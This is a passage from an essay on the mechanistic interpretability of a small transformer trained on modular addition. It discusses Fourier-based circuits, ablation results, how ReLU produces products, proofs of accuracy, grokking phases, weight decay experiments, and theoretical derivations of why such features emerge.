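The middle term is one of the products that the addition identities need.

Only two of the four heads form products in this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two both follow frequency 42, but when one gives more weight to a, the other gives correspondingly less. Since they carry almost the same information, their products cancel, and together they pass on the waves of both numbers at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the lookup table small and that these two heads compensate by amplifying the waves. Most of the multiplication at frequencies 14, 41 and 42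 must therefore take place in the hidden units.

For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with a single key frequency explained more than 85 percent of each unit's variance. The formula contains waves in a, waves in b and their products. The frequencies also stay separate in the output weights. For example, the output weights of the 44 units that worked at frequency 14 had sizeable components only for the cosine and sine at that frequency. The network therefore resembles five small adding circuits that run in parallel and combine their scores at the end.

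### Removing and replacing parts

These measurements don't change the network, so they can't show that it depends on the waves. To test whether it does, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of its computation, which is called ablation, and measured the loss again.

| Change to the trained network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 hidden units with their single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
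| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms in the hidden units | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten readout directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten readout directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the ten directions raised the network's loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 it would get by guessing evenly among all the answers. Keeping only those directions halved the original loss. Nanda and colleagues also removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits, one at a time. The loss rose markedly when they removed any of the five key frequencies, but removing any of the others did not raise it.

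This is the sort of result that mutual manipulability calls for, since the proposed algorithm predicts which changes should matter. The loss also depends on the network's answers rather than on how well a curve fits its insides. In the four networks trained from other random starts, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Removing everything else lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. (Nanda and colleagues later applied the same two ablations throughout training, as restricted loss and excluded loss.)

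Removing these parts of the network improves it because they add small, irregular amounts to the logits, which on balance slightly reduce its confidence in the right answer. The network already answered correctly before the change, and the improvement is tiny in absolute terms. With a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the network gives the wrong answers a combined probability of about one in four million, and using the fitted cosines reduces this to about one in twenty million.

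*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds a control by comparing the effect of removing a network's strongest frequencies with that of removing the same number at random. It uses networks with P = 31 trained with several learning rules, and ranks the frequencies by their strength in the first layer of weights, which requires no test data. Networks trained with one of the alternative rules also depended on their leading frequencies, but spread this dependence over more of them.

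Even good ablation results don't fully identify the algorithm, because any procedure that used the same five frequencies would fail if they were removed. The case for rotations therefore also needs the readout measurements, which show the particular combinations of sines and cosines that the identities predict.

### What the formulas leave out

The single-frequency formulas don't fit the remaining 79 hidden units well. The replacement experiment left these units unchanged, so it gives little evidence about them. Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits shows that anything these units contribute at other frequencies is unnecessary, but some of them may still help at the key frequencies.

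Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, tested such units in a simpler network without attention. Most of its 256 hidden units had a clear dominant frequency. Switching off the rest changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average over 15 random starts. It is therefore plausible that most of the 79 units also do little, but the result may not carry over because the two networks differ.

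There may be no deeper reason why every unit should have one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) gives a case in which a network with one hidden unit does not learn a single frequency. The pattern of one frequency per unit in a large network may therefore depend on having many units, or on the details of training.

The cut-off of 85 percent is also a choice. A unit just above it counts as explained even though almost 15 percent of its variation is not. The sum of five cosines leaves out 5 percent of the variance in the logits. The ablations show that the network can add without that 5 percent, but the formula is then slightly better at addition than the network it describes. This difference hardly matters for understanding how the network gets its answers right, but the account is incomplete for anyone who wants to predict the exact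 probability the network assigns to its answer for 20 + 30.

Nanda and colleagues found which waves go into the layer of hidden units and which products come out, and they approximated the step between with formulas fitted to the units' measured activity. The most important gap is that they didn't explain why ReLU, which replaces a hidden unit's total with zero when it is negative, should produce the right products. Yip and colleagues say that the layer remained a black box in this respect, even in a network that people considered well understood.

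### How ReLU produces products

ReLU turns x into x/2 + |x|/2. The first term only halves the input, so it can't multiply anything. The second term has the same value for x and −x, as x² does. Squaring a sum produces a product, since (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v².

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the network depends on the symmetric half of ReLU. They trained a network with 512 ReLU units and no attention on the whole addition table for P = 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. With |x| or x², the network still answered every sum correctly. With x or x³, which have no symmetric part, accuracy fell to about 4 percent, roughly the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers.

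The calculation is easiest to follow with x². Suppose the input weights of a hidden unit form a wave cos(wn + φ), where the phase φ says how far the wave is shifted. For the inputs a and b, the unit receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

Squaring this gives

2cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [1 + cos(w(a+b) + 2φ)]

Squaring turns half the sum into the full sum and doubles the phase. If the unit's output weights form the wave cos(wc + 2φ), with the same doubled phase, its contribution to the logits includes the required cos(w(a+b−c)). In the network that He and colleagues trained, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase.

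Each unit also contributes unwanted terms that depend on its phase. The units at a given frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so these terms cancel in the sum while the useful term adds up. He et al. compare this to a majority vote. They prove that the correct answer always gets the highest score when the activation function is x², all frequencies are present and the phases are perfectly balanced.

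One flaw remains because the factor cos²(w(a−b)/2) doesn't depend on the phase and so never cancels. This factor makes a frequency weak for some pairs of numbers, and in the sum over frequencies it creates two false peaks, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 6 and 5. Up to a common factor, the correct answer, 2, gets a logit of 2.5, the false peaks get 0.75 each, and the other four answers get −1. The correct answer still has the highest logit, but the margin is smaller than with the Clock's formula at the same overall strength.

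Yip and colleagues explained ReLU itself, without replacing it by x². They used networks with P = 59 in which the attention always gives equal weight to a and b, so the hidden units have to do all the multiplying. Their explanation starts from an exact formula. If one had a hidden unit for every possible phase, adding up their contributions would mean calculating the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

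where φ runs over a full circle. A real network has a limited number of units at each frequency, and each unit acts like one rectangle in an approximation of that area. The height of the rectangle depends on the unit's activity, and its width on the size of the unit's weights. In the network they examined most closely, the approximation was off by only 3 to 5 percent at its four key frequencies.

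They also trained 150 more networks from different random starts. In 100 of the 151 networks, every hidden unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, apart from units whose main component was a constant. The rectangles came close to the exact area for most of the key frequencies in those 100 networks. The explanation therefore fits many networks of this design, but not all.

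Swaroop built networks directly from the formulas, with random phases and no training. With cosine waves and ReLU, a network with 16 hidden units got about 4 percent of sums right modulo 97, one with 128 units got 75 percent, and one with 512 got 99.99 percent. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. The mechanism therefore works with ReLU if there are enough units for the errors to average out.

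The networks that Swaroop trained had input weights that were nearly square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, rather than smooth cosines. The frequencies and phases still obeyed the expected relation, in which the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases. In the ReLU networks built by hand, square waves at the input even gave slightly better accuracy than cosines. This makes me think the relation between phases matters more to the method than the exact shape of the waves.

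The network with P = 113 has more freedom than any of these, because two of its attention heads already produce products. Networks can also divide the work differently. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum. Its attention supplies the separate waves for a and b, and the later layer contains their products. The same identities appear, but the attention heads do less of the multiplying.

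### Turning an explanation into a proof

Ablations measure how much the network depends on the parts identified in an explanation, but not how much of the network the explanation leaves undetermined. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and his colleagues proposed the stricter test of using the explanation to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. The proof must take less time than trying every input.

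Trying every input also proves the network's accuracy, but it requires no understanding of the network. With an explanation, a program can instead build an idealized network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly. The program calculates the idealized network's margin and how far the real logits could differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must give the right answer. A good explanation makes the difference small and the calculation short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

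Gross and his colleagues first tried the method on small networks that find the largest of several numbers. These networks had attention but no hidden units, which are the hardest part of the modular addition network. The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated without any pattern that could be used in a proof.

Yip and colleagues extended the approach to hidden units. They used their rectangles to guarantee a limit on the error in this layer without running the layer on every pair of inputs. The limit was 48 to 70 percent of the size of the signal, while the actual error was 3 to 5 percent. A limit below 100 percent shows that the explanation is at least partly right, but this one is more than ten times the actual error. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the network places its rectangles.

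Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proved guarantees on the accuracy of whole networks. They trained 100 networks to compose permutations of five objects, a harder task related to modular addition. For roughly half of the networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy near 100 percent and took about a third of the time needed to test every input. Wu and colleagues inspected the other half, for which the proof gave no guarantee, and found that many of these networks departed from the proposed algorithm in ways nobody had noticed before.

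Wu and colleagues also compared proofs with interventions such as ablations. Other researchers had explained the same kind of network using cosets, which are certain regular subsets of the permutations, and had supported this with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it. They conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for one. A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may have relied on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

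This is a reason to be somewhat careful with the ablations on the P = 113 network, even though they are unusually clean. None of these proofs covers that network. The network is known to be accurate, but a proof would show whether the rotations, together with an account of its attention heads and ReLU units, are enough to derive that accuracy from the weights. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes another kind of automatic check, in which a solver either confirms that part of a network makes the same decisions as a short program for every input in a stated range, or returns an input on which they differ. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), methods with guarantees of this kind still work only on small models, and the P = 113 network, with 226,000 weights, is small by that standard.

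## The case that the levels were joined in this network

Between about epoch 1,400 and epoch 9,400, the network with P = 113 gets every training sum right but does badly on the rest, and its test score barely changes. Nanda and colleagues knew which algorithm the finished network used, so they looked for its parts in earlier versions of the network. They found that the rotations form during this period, well before test accuracy jumps. If they are right, one had to know the algorithm to see what training was doing, and one needs the training history to explain why a nearly complete algorithm did not show in the test score. The two explanations would then depend on each other, not just be compatible.

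### Measures taken from the algorithm

A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly during training and precedes an abrupt change in performance. Boaz Barak and his colleagues introduced the idea in 2022. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) recounts how they applied it to sparse parity, a task where a network must determine whether a few relevant bits of a long string add up to an odd number. They started from a mathematical argument about what training would amplify, whereas Nanda and colleagues started from a trained network and turned its ablations into measures they could calculate at any epoch.

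Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. It should fall as the rotations form.

Excluded loss is the training loss with only the key frequencies removed. It should be low while the network relies on stored answers and rise as the network starts to rely on rotations. It has to use the training set, because stored answers don't help with other sums.

These losses can distinguish rotations from memorization. In an idealized network that has only memorized, the correct answer has a logit of 20 on every training pair, and every other logit is 0. The stored answers are spread over thousands of waves, so the key frequencies contain very little of them. Keeping only those frequencies leaves a peak of about 0.5 at the correct answer and a loss of about 4.2, compared with 4.73 for even guessing. Removing them lowers the correct logit from 20 to about 19.5, and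 the network still gets every training sum right. If a network instead adds only by rotations at these frequencies, keeping only them changes nothing, and removing them leaves no answer.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, measures how unevenly a set of weights divides its strength among the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues calculate it for the lookup table and for the combined output weights. It is 0 if all 56 frequencies are equally strong, and 0.91 if five are equally strong and the rest are absent. It should rise as the network loses unneeded frequencies. The total squared weight, which is the sum of the squares of all the weights, should fall if weight decay is replacing stored answers with a method that uses smaller weights.

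One objection is that these losses are defined in hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier versions of the network. Nobody watching this network at epoch 5,000 would have known which five frequencies it would end up using. Restricted loss was also certain to end low, so only when it falls is informative.

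Nanda and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in a footnote, which is to calculate the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest value. This requires no knowledge of the final network. They report that the resulting curves look broadly similar but do not show them. The method still assumes that the network will use waves, but a researcher could learn that from other networks trained on the same task.

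### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues divide the training run into three phases, followed by a stable period that lasts until epoch 40,000.

| Measure | Memorization, epochs 0 to 1,400 | Circuit formation, 1,400 to 9,400 | Cleanup, 9,400 to 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
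| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | Roughly flat | Rises slowly at most | Rises sharply |

During memorization, excluded loss falls along with the ordinary training loss. The network is therefore learning the training answers without the key frequencies.

During circuit formation, excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays flat. The network's answers to the training sums are as good as before, but they depend more and more on the key frequencies. This change would be hard to notice from the answers. Restricted loss begins to fall in the same period, and the total squared weight falls smoothly, so the network reaches the same training loss with smaller weights.

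During cleanup, the total squared weight drops more steeply and the Gini coefficients rise, because the network is losing its other waves. Test loss falls sharply at the same time. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay is removing the memorizing components, which the network no longer needs.

The same sequence appeared in the four networks with other random starts. All five networks finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. In a two-layer transformer, excluded loss also changed fairly smoothly before the network grokked. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) repeats the analysis on a network that composes permutations of five objects and finds the same phases.

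Construction and removal overlap. Restricted loss keeps falling throughout cleanup, so the rotations are still getting stronger while the stored answers disappear. Cleanup may also come earlier in other networks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* describes five networks with P = 31 that fit their training sets by epoch 100. Their circuits became concentrated during the delay, as the networks gained the ability to generalize, and changed little after grokking. The evidence that rotations form before the jump seems stronger than the evidence for a separate final cleanup phase.

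### Why the test score lags behind

A network adds up the contributions of all its hidden units, and it cannot turn off the stored answers and use only the rotations. Units that help store the answer to 20 + 30 respond to 20 and 30, so they also respond somewhat to 20 + 64 and raise the logits of irrelevant answers. The combined effect of the memorizing units favours the correct answer on training pairs but is more or less random on unseen pairs.

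Adding random amounts to the logits can cause many errors when there are 112 wrong answers, because only one of them has to overtake the correct one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rotations put the correct answer 2 points ahead of every wrong answer, and the memorizing units add a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 to each logit. The largest amount added to any wrong answer is then typically about 5 points, and the network gets only about 8 percent of unseen sums right. If the random amounts shrink to a quarter of that size while the rotations stay the same, it gets about 91 percent right. A steady decline in leftover memorization can therefore produce a steep rise in accuracy.

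Nanda and colleagues measured the network's accuracy using only the five key frequencies. During training, this restricted network did better on unseen sums than the complete one. The network had already learned to generalize, but its other components kept this from showing in its overall accuracy.

This explains why there is a delay but not how long it lasts. Nanda and colleagues concede that they cannot predict when the jump will come. One cannot tell from the account, for instance, which of their five networks would generalize first.

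### Experiments with weight decay

The total squared weight falls in both of the later phases, and Nanda and colleagues take this as a sign that weight decay drives those phases. The fall alone does not show this, because training also changes the weights to lower the loss, and those changes could move the network towards a solution that happens to have smaller weights. Testing the effect of weight decay requires changing it and seeing how training differs.

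In the run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose. This is more informative than the network's failure to generalize, because if weight decay only removed the stored answers, the rotations should still have formed alongside them and excluded loss should have risen. In this setting, weight decay seems necessary for building the circuit as well as for removing the stored answers.

Stronger weight decay also shortened the delay. Networks took about 3,000 epochs to grok with weight decay at 3, between 5,000 and 10,000 at 1, and about 20,000 at 0.3, so a tenfold increase in weight decay cut the delay by a factor of about seven. (The appendix swaps the 3,000 and 20,000 figures. This must be a mistake, because the same sentence says that weaker decay makes grokking slower.)

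In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), Manir and Rupa found that very strong decay prevents networks from forming the representation that modular addition needs.

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) changed weight decay for 500 epochs and then restored it, starting at many different points before generalization. They recorded how much earlier or later each network generalized. For addition modulo 67, one of their tasks, they used 16 random starts and about 68,000 altered runs. Early in the delay, the size of the change had no stable relation to its effect. Later, but still before test accuracy rose, more decay reliably made networks generalize sooner and less decay made them generalize later, with larger changes having larger effects. By then, the changes had much more effect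 on when a network generalized than on which solution it reached.

This is good evidence that weight decay controls the pace in the later part of the delay. Lin and Wang also show that the size of the weights is a poor guide to what weight decay is doing. They trained a network on a simpler task, classifying whether or not two numbers were both odd or both even. The overall size of the weights stayed within about 4 percent of its starting value throughout the delay, because the updates from the loss roughly replaced what decay removed. Even so, changes in weight decay had an orderly effect on the timing.

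Nanda and colleagues also tried two other methods of discouraging complicated solutions, and only one produced grokking. Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training. With a fifth or half of the units off at a time, all three networks at each setting grokked. An L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of each weight and so tends to push many weights to zero, did not produce grokking at any of the three strengths they tried. They speculate that dropout and weight decay both spread a computation over many units, as Fourier multiplication requires, whereas the L1 penalty concentrates it in a few. If so, the algorithm explains why some training methods produce grokking and others don't. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it on a new method.

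The dropout networks also limit what we can infer from the Gini coefficient. Their lookup tables had coefficients between 0.19 and 0.26, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for one-layer networks that used weight decay, the same P and larger training sets. The dropout networks still answered more than 99 percent of sums correctly, so a network can generalize without first concentrating its lookup table on a few frequencies.

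Weight decay is not the only possible cause of grokking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked without it while their weights grew, and presents this as evidence against the cleanup account. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found that networks trained without weight decay can also concentrate on a few frequencies, although it calls this result very superficial. So the cleanup account may be right about the P = 113 network but not about every network that groks modular addition.

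### Experiments with the amount of data

The amount of data changes the delay, but with P = 113 the training loss fell at about the same rate whatever share of the pairs Nanda and colleagues used. This fits the account, because storing more answers should take more weight, while the rotations are the same however many examples there are. A larger training set should therefore favor rotations more strongly over a stored list.

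The same reasoning may explain why the smaller modulus P = 53 needed stronger weight decay. With fewer answers to store, the network could memorize them using smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues suggest that training therefore had to penalize large weights more heavily before rotations became the better solution.

The results for P = 401 are harder to explain. Networks trained on 20 percent of the pairs, about 32,000 examples, generalized immediately, while those trained on 10 percent, about 16,000 examples, never did. Yet 3,830 examples were enough at P = 113, so the number of examples cannot be the only factor. Nanda and colleagues also found no long delay before generalization at this modulus, though one might expect one at some training fraction between immediate success and permanent failure. They tried only a few fractions.

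They also trained transformers on tasks without a modulus, including ordinary addition of five-digit numbers. When the network received new examples at every step, it almost never saw the same pair twice, so memorizing would have helped little. Training and test loss fell together, though still in sudden drops that coincided with the network learning individual digits of the answer. When the network had only 700 examples to reuse, it memorized them first and generalized later. Two other tasks, continuing a repeated sequence and picking out a particular kind of symbol, produced grokking with 512 examples but not with unlimited examples.

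Limited data therefore explains the gap between the training score and the test score, but not why learning is sudden. Abrupt drops occur even when the network has no stored answers to clear away, so masking cannot fully explain the jump.

Nanda and colleagues speculate that the rest comes from the parts of an algorithm depending on each other. Improving the lookup table helps little if later layers cannot yet combine its waves, and improving those layers helps little if the table is still disordered. At first, each improvement barely lowers the loss, so the weights change slowly. As each part gets better, improving the others becomes more useful, and learning accelerates. They think the random initial weights probably contain rough fragments of useful circuits, which training then strengthens. This hypothesis is a promising way to connect the algorithm with the pace of learning, which would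 depend on how many parts have to work together.

### How philosophers have used the case

Millière and Buckner cite the network as evidence against the view that language models are giant lookup tables of stored inputs and outputs. They grant that the memorization phase fits this view, but argue that the later phases show transformers can learn general procedures that work like rules.

They also place this kind of research in the tradition of Craver's work on the brain, and they too hold that a complete mathematical description is not enough to explain what a network does. By that standard, the best explanation of the network's failures at epoch 5,000 is that it contains rotations, but leftover memorization overwhelms them.

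The finished network is almost enough for Millière and Buckner's argument, because it adds by rotation and so is not a lookup table. Its training history also shows that the same network can start as something close to a lookup table and stop being one while its training score stays the same. The case shows what transformers can learn, but not what any particular language model has learned. Millière and Buckner are therefore more cautious about whether language models build models of the real world, which they think would take a much larger reorganization.

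Beckmann and Queloz make more use of the history in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They distinguish three kinds of understanding a model might have: of concepts, of facts about the world, and of principles that connect many facts. A model gains principled understanding when it stops relying on memorized facts and finds a circuit that connects them. The signs are that it can deal with new cases and has compressed many separate facts into one rule. They regard the P = 113 network as a striking example.

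If the network stopped relying on memorized answers, it must have relied on them before, and excluded loss is the best evidence that it did. The evidence for compression is less direct. The total squared weight falls, but a network with smaller weights does not necessarily contain a simpler rule. Beckmann and Queloz also cite DeMoss and colleagues, who found that estimates of a network's complexity rise during memorization and fall as the network generalizes.

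Beckmann and Queloz summarize the phases slightly differently from the original account by Nanda and colleagues. They describe the circuit as growing while memorized information disappears, whereas the original puts most of the growth before the removal. The difference matters because the case for hidden progress depends on the circuit being there before the test score improves.

Beckmann and Queloz think that language models mostly combine many partial methods, even for ordinary addition, and they do not conclude that these models usually understand in this way. One can accept the whole account of the network without calling any of it understanding.

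### Constraint, intervention and independence

Findings about the algorithm rule out serious hypotheses about training. Nanda and colleagues found that the contribution of each key frequency to the logits grows steadily before the jump in test performance. This is evidence against Beren Millidge's suggestion, reasonable given only the long flat test curve, that a network might drift at random among solutions that fit the training data until it happens on one that generalizes. The requirement of mutual constraint is clearly met in this direction.

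The constraint is looser in the other direction, from training history to algorithm. The fall in total squared weight is consistent with a switch to an algorithm that needs smaller weights, but algorithms other than the one found here could also meet that condition. No one would have inferred rotations from the training history alone, much less the particular way this network combines its waves.

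The requirement that interventions have predictable effects is partly met. Removing everything except the key frequencies improves the unfinished network's answers to unseen sums, as the masking explanation predicts. Removing weight decay prevents the circuit from forming, and strengthening it shortens the delay. These results support the predicted direction of the effects but give no formula for their size, and they don't meet the stricter requirement of predicting when the parts will form. Nanda and colleagues also ablated components of the logits rather than the weights. A stronger experiment would remove memorizing components from the weights at, say, epoch 8,000, continue training, and check whether the network generalizes sooner.

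The case is weakest on independent evidence. Restricted loss, excluded loss and the Gini coefficients all come from the same Fourier transform, and the two losses also use the same five frequencies. The total squared weight is computed without the Fourier transform, and its rate of change shifts at about the boundaries between the phases. This is a useful check, although Nanda and colleagues could see all these curves when they drew the boundaries.

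Measures that do not depend on the task would be a better check. *Two Speeds of Learning* claims that its measures reveal hidden progress in modular addition and other tasks without any analysis of the algorithm. If this is correct, the progress is probably not an artifact of choosing the right waves. It would also weaken the claim that one must know the algorithm to see the progress. One would still need the algorithm to say what is progressing, and the paper accepts that its measures are harder to interpret in terms of the task.

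Measures such as restricted loss do not always give early warning. Lin and Wang adapted restricted loss to their odd-and-even task, using runs in which the delay lasted at least 5,000 epochs. The adapted measure started to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did.

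## The case for deriving everything from a theory of learning

Nanda and colleagues had to train their network before they could identify its algorithm, and they had to identify the algorithm before they could measure its growth. A theorist would like to predict both in advance. The architecture, the data, the training rule and the random initial weights together determine every step of training, so in principle someone could derive the algorithm, the order in which its parts form and the length of the delay before the network generalizes, all without examining a trained network. On this view, a mathematical theory of learning unites the explanations, and reverse engineering supplies the facts that the theory has to explain.

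### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is already emerging, and they call it learning mechanics. It should start from a basic description of how networks are trained, and it should quantitatively predict the course of training, the internal representations, the final weights and the performance. The name is an analogy with mechanics, which studies how forces move objects through space. Training moves a network through the space of possible weights, and the gradient acts as the force.

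Researchers who train networks write the equations of motion themselves and can record every weight at every step, whereas physicists had to infer their equations from observations. According to Simon and colleagues, the obstacle is therefore complexity, because a great many weights affect each other nonlinearly and nobody has a good mathematical description of natural data. They recommend solving simple cases exactly, as physicists did with the hydrogen atom, and then looking for the same behaviour in complicated ones. Networks that learn modular arithmetic are among their examples of simple cases.

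Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of trained networks, to biology, and learning mechanics, a theory of training, to physics. They consider interpretability still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. A theory of training would be quantitative, but too low-level to explain by itself what a network's parts mean. Theorists could explain why circuits form and check common assumptions in interpretability, such as that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space, or that a circuit sits in a few identifiable components. In return, reverse engineers give theorists precise targets. Simon and colleagues cite the Fourier features in algebraic tasks as one that has already led to new theory.

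The derivations that followed all concern networks much simpler than the transformer with P = 113, and each relies on its own assumptions.

### Weights written by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a formula for weights that perform modular addition. His network has one hidden layer and no attention, and each hidden unit squares its input instead of applying ReLU. A hidden unit has three sets of weights, one for the first number, one for the second and one for the answers. In Gromov's formula, the three sets are waves of the same frequency with phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃.

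Squaring multiplies the two input waves, and the useful term in the logits becomes

cos(w(a+b−c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases drop out and this term peaks at the correct answer. The other terms keep their random phases and mostly cancel across the hidden units.

Separate phases for the two numbers are an advantage. The network that He and colleagues studied applies the same input weights to both numbers, which leaves false peaks at 2a and 2b. With two independent phases, those peaks cancel along with the other unwanted terms.

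Gromov's formula also covers functions that transform each number separately and then add the results, such as a² + b². For (a + b)² it gets only about half the answers right, because a square has two roots and the formula does not distinguish between them. His networks also learned modular multiplication, but he had no formula for their weights. He also could not predict which functions a network would generalize on. His networks failed to generalize on a³ + ab² + b even with more than 90 percent of the table in the training set.

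A formula like this shows that a solution exists, which doesn't mean that training will find it. Gromov's evidence on that point is experimental. He trained networks with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, and in both cases φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ ended up close to zero for most hidden units, more tightly so with AdamW. The networks grokked under plain gradient descent without any weight decay. Their weights also began to grow when generalization set in, whereas the total squared weight of the P = 113 network fell. A theory that made shrinking weights essential to grokking would therefore get Gromov's networks wrong. (He trained them on squared error rather than the usual loss, which may matter here.)

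### Why every frequency should appear

The same network could get every sum right in many other ways. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why training should prefer waves. They answer that waves give the largest margin for weights of a given size. The size must be fixed because scaling up all the weights also widens the margin.

They had reason to expect training to favour large margins. Wei and colleagues had proved in 2019 that, as a penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the best solution to the penalized training problem approaches the largest margin possible for weights of that size. The margin here is the smallest over all pairs of numbers, so a single weak answer lowers it.

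Morwani and colleagues' theorem makes these assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer, and its hidden units square their inputs.
- It has at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, which is 448 for p = 113.
- The training set contains the whole addition table.
- The size of the weights is an unusual measure, which takes the length of each hidden unit's weight vector, cubes it and adds up the cubes.

Under these conditions, every solution with the largest possible margin has a single frequency in each hidden unit, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears somewhere in the network. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates the theorem in full, including the relation that the two input phases add up to the output phase. Gromov chose this relation because it made his formula work, but in the theorem it follows from maximizing the margin.

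The highest wrong logit depends on all the hidden units at once, so one can't work out what each unit contributes to the margin. In their proof, Morwani and colleagues replace the highest wrong logit with the average of the wrong logits. The average can't exceed the highest, so the gap between the correct logit and this average is an upper limit on the true margin. This gap is also a sum over hidden units, so they can look for the best single unit, which has a single frequency and matching phases. They then combine such units so that all the wrong answers get the same logit. This makes the average equal to the highest, so the network reaches the upper limit.

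Adding all the frequencies at equal strength does exactly this. The case of 3 + 6 modulo 7 shows it, with the strengths of the frequencies always adding up to 1:

| Frequencies | Correct logit | Average wrong logit | Highest wrong logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | −0.17 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2, half each | 1 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2 and 3, a third each | 1 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 1.17 |

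The choice of frequencies has no effect on the average. It affects only how far the highest wrong logit rises above it.

The reverse engineers showed that a network uses waves, and the theorem gives a reason why it should. Morwani and colleagues also construct weights that fit the whole table without concentrating on any frequencies, and these have a smaller margin. Their method works on other tasks, including sparse parity and the composition of elements in other groups, where standard building blocks from group theory replace waves. An explanation that applies across tasks is closer to what Levy wanted from unity than any account of a single network.

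But the theorem doesn't explain how training reaches the best solution it describes. The evidence that training gets there is again experimental, since the networks that Morwani and colleagues trained with a small penalty approached the predicted margin. The training set also contains the whole addition table, so there are no unseen sums and no delay in generalizing to them.

### How one frequency wins

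Deriving the route requires equations for how the weights change. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version of training for two-layer networks that start from very small weights. At first the hidden units are dormant, and they slowly turn towards useful directions with little effect on the loss. Then one of them starts to grow quickly and the loss drops. The active units adjust until the loss levels off, and later another dormant unit starts to grow, so the loss curve looks like a staircase.

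For modular addition with squared units, this scheme predicts that the network learns its Fourier features one at a time, from the largest coefficient to the smallest. One-hot vectors contain all frequencies equally, so the random initial weights would have to determine the order. Kunin and colleagues prove that the scheme matches continuous gradient descent for a simpler class called diagonal linear networks, in the limit of vanishing initial weights, but for modular addition it is an approximation.

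He and colleagues follow the frequencies inside each hidden unit. A unit with random weights starts out as a mixture of all of them. For each frequency, call the strength of its input wave α and that of its output wave β, and let D be the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. In a trained unit D is close to zero. While the weights are small, He and colleagues find approximately

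rate of change of α = 2p αβ cos D

rate of change of β = p α² cos D

rate of change of D = −p (4β − α²/β) sin D

No term connects one frequency to another, so each grows independently. A frequency grows fastest when D is near zero, and D generally moves towards zero as the frequency grows. Growth also speeds up with size, so a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned, with α equal to √2 times β in both, and one starts 10 percent stronger. By the time the stronger one has grown a hundredfold, the weaker one has grown only tenfold, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.1 to 11.

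He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the initial weights are the tickets. They prove that if all the frequencies in a unit start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate. This fits Nanda and colleagues' observation that networks with different random initial weights ended up with different key frequencies. However, nobody has proved the result for a transformer.

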